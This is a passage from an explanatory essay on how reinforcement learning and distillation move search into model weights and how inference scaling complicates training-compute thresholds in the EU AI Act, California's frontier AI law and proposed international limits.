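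Imitation also took little compute. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the student learned from about 800,000 samples. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass of fine-tuning would take about $8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, excluding the compute used to build R1 and generate the samples. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

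Some small models could use long chains of reasoning that they failed to develop on their own. In DeepSeek's early tests, direct reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, because their answers became repetitive as they got longer. It did improve a different 7-billion-parameter model that was already specialised in mathematics. With distillation, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters beat GPT-4o on mathematical benchmarks.

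All of these students still search by writing long chains of thought. Taking a vote among 64 chains raised the 32-billion-parameter student's AIME score by another 10.7 points. Distillation taught the student to use inference compute well, but it didn't remove the need for that compute.

### Learning to take shortcuts

A model might learn to shorten its chain of steps without dropping it entirely. One approach is self-distillation, which Molfetta and colleagues used with board games. In self-distillation, a copy of the model guides its training, and this copy usually receives a correct solution instead of a search trace. In principle, the model would then produce answers without searching that it previously needed a search to find.

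Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, found that much of the reported gain disappears when models are tested on problems they haven't trained on. An earlier study of SDPO had trained and tested models on the same programming problems, hiding only some of the software tests during training. Adhinarta and colleagues instead kept half of the problems out of training. After 200 steps of SDPO, Qwen3-8B's score had risen by 23.1 points on the training problems but fallen by 2.5 points on the new ones. Ordinary GRPO raised the score on new problems by 3.7 points.

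The pattern was similar in science. SDPO models that trained on chemistry questions improved greatly at chemistry but lost an average of 16.6 points in the other four subjects tested, while GRPO models gained 1.6.

Another form of self-distillation uses a copy of the model with thinking mode on to teach the model with thinking mode off. Showing the copy a reference solution hardly changed its predictions. Most of the gain came from the model learning to reason at length again in the mode meant for direct answers, so this isn't really evidence of shorter reasoning either. Adhinarta and colleagues also cite studies in which self-distillation did shorten the reasoning but hurt performance, because a copy that has been given the answer rarely expresses doubt, and a model that imitates it gets less practice at catching mistakes.

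### Ord's exchange rate for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to reduce the tokens a model needs for a given score, but slowly. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

The estimate comes from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. They plot accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale, one for reinforcement learning and the other for inference. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord judged that each covered a hundredfold increase. A later version of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* includes a copy of the charts with relative numbers that confirm this.

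Over that range, more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, and more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. If each tenfold increase adds $a$ points for inference and $b$ points for reinforcement learning, equal gains require

$$\text{RL multiple} = (\text{inference multiple})^{a/b}.$$

Ord describes the reinforcement learning slope as almost exactly half the other, so $a/b = 2$ and a factor of 100 becomes 10,000. The result is sensitive to small differences in the slope. A rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, which gives a factor of 4,300 instead. A similar chart for o3, where accuracy rose from 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase, gives about 7,400.

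Ord also compared successive models. OpenAI's o3 was trained with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3, which would fit another tenfold increase. A threefold reduction in tokens for each tenfold increase in training agrees with the charts, since the square root of 10 is just over 3.

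The returns may be weak partly because answers get longer during training, as R1-Zero's did. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps. In that case, 100 times more compute allows only ten times as many steps, which alone could halve the slope.

Ord argued that reinforcement learning helps mostly by making longer reasoning chains useful. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet 3.6, using data from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. At the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from chains about 30 times longer, which the user pays for with every question.

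Ord then estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more pretraining would take a million times more reinforcement learning. He assumes that matching 100 times more training takes 1,000 times more inference, a figure he attributes partly to Jones, and the estimate is the square of that figure. But Jones's published rate gives 225, which squares to about 50,000. Using Jones's measurement, Ord's estimate is about twenty times too high, though reinforcement learning would still scale very poorly.

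Such an exchange rate doesn't mean that inference could have replaced the training. Critics of the essay pointed out that a model before reinforcement learning, given 100 times more inference, would probably not match a version with 10,000 times more training. The charts cover the steep middle of each curve, and an untrained model's curve may flatten far below the trained model's. Ord's own account of longer chains supports this, since an untrained model can't make good use of so many tokens. Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, although the dispute over pass@k shows that this is hard to prove.

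### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI accepted much of this. It agreed that when a model can already solve a task with more inference, using that inference often seems more efficient than doing more reinforcement learning. It also agreed that the gains come largely with longer reasoning chains, and that reinforcement learning doesn't particularly seem to fit more steps into each pass through the network.

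It objected to the 10,000-fold figure mainly because the data are thin. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbered axes, although the labelled copy partly answers this objection. Better algorithms could also change the rate. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as much as GRPO for each tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI's slope doubled, $a/b$ would fall to 1, and 100 times more reinforcement learning would match 100 times more inference. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently at first, because it was a small part of the total.

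Epoch AI also disputed that long chains would stay expensive. The price of reaching a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. For example, in April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is equivalent to fivefold over a full year.

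Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of performance fell by the same 5 to 10 times a year across knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software benchmarks. But the cost of running the newest models rose by 3 to 18 times a year over the same period, because they were bigger and reasoned for longer. Users who always want the best model may therefore pay more, even though last year's performance has become much cheaper.

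Moving search into the weights can explain only part of the fall in price. For GPQA Diamond, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses estimates that cheaper hardware lowers the price by a factor of about 1.3 a year and better algorithms by a factor of about 3.2 (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). The estimate for algorithms covers a lot besides distillation, including software that produces the same tokens with less computation. Competition between companies also lowers prices.

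Epoch AI expects limits. Models below some size may be unable to act as capable general agents however they learn, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle. These models also tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the fall for ordinary work.

### What it costs to train the search in

Training has moved the most search into model weights in games, where a network's single evaluation of a position can replace thousands of weak simulations. Language models have learned to do short procedures and some mathematics without the written steps they once needed. On longer problems, training has mainly made their written search more efficient.

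More training is worthwhile if it saves more compute at inference than it uses. Suppose pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.01, roughly as Ord describes the first reasoning models. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold uses another 0.09 units and, at Ord's rate, cuts the tokens needed for the same performance to about a third. This reduces total compute if the developer would otherwise use more than about 0.14 units on inference.

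By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that the company had trained Grok 4 with about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If one unit is the compute used for pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would take 9 more units. It would reduce total compute only if inference would otherwise use more than 13.5 units. Even if better algorithms doubled the slope, so that ten times more training saved nine-tenths of the tokens, the threshold would fall only to 10 units.

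## What follows for rules based on training compute?

Some laws place extra duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Regulators want to identify these models early. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but its developer knows roughly how much compute the training will take. For years, models trained with more compute were fairly predictably more capable, so a compute threshold could pick out a handful of models and exempt the rest of the industry. Search weakens this link, because a model can also gain ability from compute used after training, or from training data that took a lot of compute to generate.

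### How the thresholds count search

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (current as of July 2026). The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission gained new enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

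The threshold is only a first filter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its training compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The preamble to the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Recital 111*) counts synthetic data generation toward training compute, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, interpret the rules in more detail. According to a circulated text of the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten should count the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible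 synthetic data.

Counting the discarded attempts can push a model over the EU threshold. Suppose a developer pretrains a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, has it write 64 trillion tokens of attempted solutions, and fine-tunes it on the one-sixteenth that pass. Pretraining and fine-tuning together take about $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, well below the threshold. Generating the attempts takes another $9 \times 10^{24}$, which brings the total to $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, above the threshold. If a separate, larger model wrote the solutions, it is unclear from the preamble whether that model's own training also counts toward the total.

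California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, has a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. That list doesn't mention synthetic data. The computation for a model's attempts during reinforcement learning presumably counts, because the training can't run without them. It is less clear whether a developer must count the computation used to generate traces separately for later fine-tuning, although the two methods can involve almost the same computation.

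The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed much lower limits as part of an international agreement that would stop work on superintelligence until it is safe to continue. As Ruiloba Portilla describes the proposal, it would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, require approval and oversight above $10^{22}$, and prohibit post-training above $10^{23}$. By the earlier estimate, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's traces took roughly $8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, less than a hundredth of the proposed post-training limit. Such a limit therefore does little to restrict fine-tuning on traces unless it also counts the compute used to generate them.

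### More inference at deployment

In the GovAI technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) describes two ways around training-compute thresholds. A developer can give a modest model far more inference compute when it answers users' questions, or use the extra compute internally to generate training data for a better model of similar size.

In Ord's example of extra inference at deployment, a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with $10^{27}$. By the rule of thumb in Ord's earlier essay for Forethought, each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. Four tenfold increases in inference would therefore match 2.8 tenfold increases in training compute, close to the three in the example.

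Whether this way around a threshold saves compute overall depends on how many questions people ask. Under the Chinchilla rule, $10^{24}$ operations are enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters. If an ordinary answer is 1,000 tokens long, an answer with 10,000 times as much inference takes about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations. About 550,000 of these answers use as much compute as training the model did, and about 550 million use as much as the developer saved by not training the larger model. Someone with a few thousand important questions would keep almost all of that saving, but a popular chatbot would use it up quickly.

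Heavy inference also limits how many copies of a model can run. If each task takes a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so a new model has less effect at release. Ord suggests that the first systems to match people at a job might even cost more than the people do, which would give researchers and policymakers time to study them before they spread. Stealing a model would be less attractive to anyone who wanted to run it on a large scale, because the thief would still have to pay for the inference. That cost would deter a thief less if they only wanted help with a few tasks, such as acquiring a weapon.

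Outsiders can observe much of what happens at deployment. Developers sell the extra inference, so anyone with enough money can test what it adds.

Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest that extra inference at deployment weakens training-compute thresholds only modestly, because models with more training compute stayed ahead at every token budget. Returns to extra tokens also diminished as budgets grew, in every release period. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP is therefore unlikely to match one trained with $10^{27}$ FLOP just by writing longer answers. The larger of OpenAI's two open models also tended to gain more from extra tokens on harder benchmarks, which matters because the tasks that regulators worry about are likely to be hard.

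In the same data, the number of tokens that models can use before their scores stop rising has generally grown, and newer models score higher with the same number of tokens. A threshold that is adequate now may therefore let through more capable models in a few years, though the EU law requires the Commission to adjust its threshold when necessary. Ruiloba Portilla had too few models to tell whether the trade-off between training and inference is changing. The benchmarks mostly cover science and other subjects with checkable answers, and they leave out repeated sampling with a filter, which a user with one hard question and a good verifier would probably choose.

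### Inference inside the laboratory

If the developer uses the extra inference to generate training data instead, it runs that inference only once. If the next model retained the whole gain, it could give better answers with the ordinary amount of compute, and the developer could run as many copies as before. In practice, language models have retained only part of the gain and still rely on long chains of thought. If a search uses 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer and training cuts that to 33 times, the developer can run about three times as many copies as with the original search, but only about 3% as many as with ordinary answers.

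Ord considers two versions of this approach. In one, a developer uses search to produce a lot of good data for pretraining a new model. This would mostly allow ordinary scaling to continue, and the resulting training runs would still cross the thresholds. In the other, the developer repeats the cycle of search and training, as in AlphaGo Zero. Each round might take much less time than a new pretraining run, so progress could be fast. Ord did not know whether this would work for language models, and in October 2025 wrote that the lack of a successful example was a reason for doubt.

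The EU's count would include the inference used in either version. Ord worries that crossing the threshold leads to oversight only when the developer places the model on the EU market. A company could greatly improve its best model without anyone outside knowing. Regulators would have less warning, and the public would have no chance to try the model before a much more capable one appeared.

EU law offers slightly more protection than this suggests. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training ends. The exemption for models used purely internally does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). However, a provider is a company that places a model on the EU market, and the internal-use rule concerns models that a company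 builds into a system it makes available or puts into service. A model that only writes training data and that no customer uses doesn't clearly fit either description.

Regulators would also have to check the figures they receive. In November 2026, several policy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, raised this problem in a letter to EU leaders. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they wrote that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as those about compute use. Compute for search would be especially hard to verify because a company can generate traces on many separate computers, months before training, and may end up using only some of them.

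Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of the loop in public data and could show only that the conditions for it exist. Smaller models and falling running costs make reasoning traces much cheaper to produce, but developers would want both for their customers anyway. These trends are weak evidence that anyone is running the loop, but public data can't rule it out.

### Do developers hold back their strongest models?

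Gwern expected companies to use models like o1 largely to produce training data, and thought outsiders might never see some of the intermediate models. DeepSeek reported training weaker models on R1's output, and Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. But the companies also released R1 and o1 for customers to use.

OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations shows that a company can have a much stronger model than any it has released. But that model was still in training, and every model goes through a period when only its developer can use it. Neither company's account shows a developer withholding a finished model to use it as a source of data. The lack of such an example is only weak evidence against Gwern's prediction, because a company that did this would have little reason to announce it.

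A company can release a model and still use it to generate training data, so it would need another reason to keep the model private. It might be short of chips, since chips that are serving customers can't generate traces at the same time. It might also worry that competitors would train on the model's answers, and R1's students show how much a smaller model can gain that way. But a company that withholds its best model gives up revenue and may lose customers to a competitor that releases one. These pressures could easily lead to a delay of some months instead of permanent secrecy. Even a delay matters for regulation if the company can use the hidden model to train its successor in the meantime.

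### Inference budgets in safety tests

Noam Brown has pointed out that safety tests run on small inference budgets miss what a user with a larger budget could obtain. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 0.5% of its attempts. A test with ten attempts has a 95% chance of recording no successes. A user who makes 1,000 attempts and can recognise a success has a better than 99% chance of getting one.

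A larger budget helps more when the user can check the results. Someone trying to break into a computer system learns almost immediately whether an attempt has worked. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might need weeks of laboratory work to find out that one set of instructions was wrong, so a thousand candidate answers would be much less useful. A safety test should therefore specify the number of attempts, the length of each and the kind of verifier available. Testers can't always match the largest budget a user might have, but they can measure how quickly the success rate rises over a smaller range and estimate the rate at larger budgets.

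Ord recommends that regulators account for extra inference when they assess a model's risks, and notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already requires developers to do so. He also suggests thresholds based on what a model can do with a large inference budget. The EU could introduce these under its existing law, because the Commission can designate models by their capabilities. California's law doesn't allow this.

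Ord also suggests keeping the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations for most models and lowering it to perhaps $10^{24}$ for those whose post-training lets them use a lot of inference. This would be more complicated to apply, and because reasoning models are now common, the lower threshold might cover a large part of the industry. In the essay for Forethought, Ord points out that if deployment inference were added to the count, the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another.

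Capability tests also require access to the model, so they can't reveal what a company has built but not released. Ord therefore recommends requiring companies to disclose their systems' current capabilities and their near-term plans to improve them. He also sees a case for rules that apply to a whole company, which could cover its internal models even if it never sells them.
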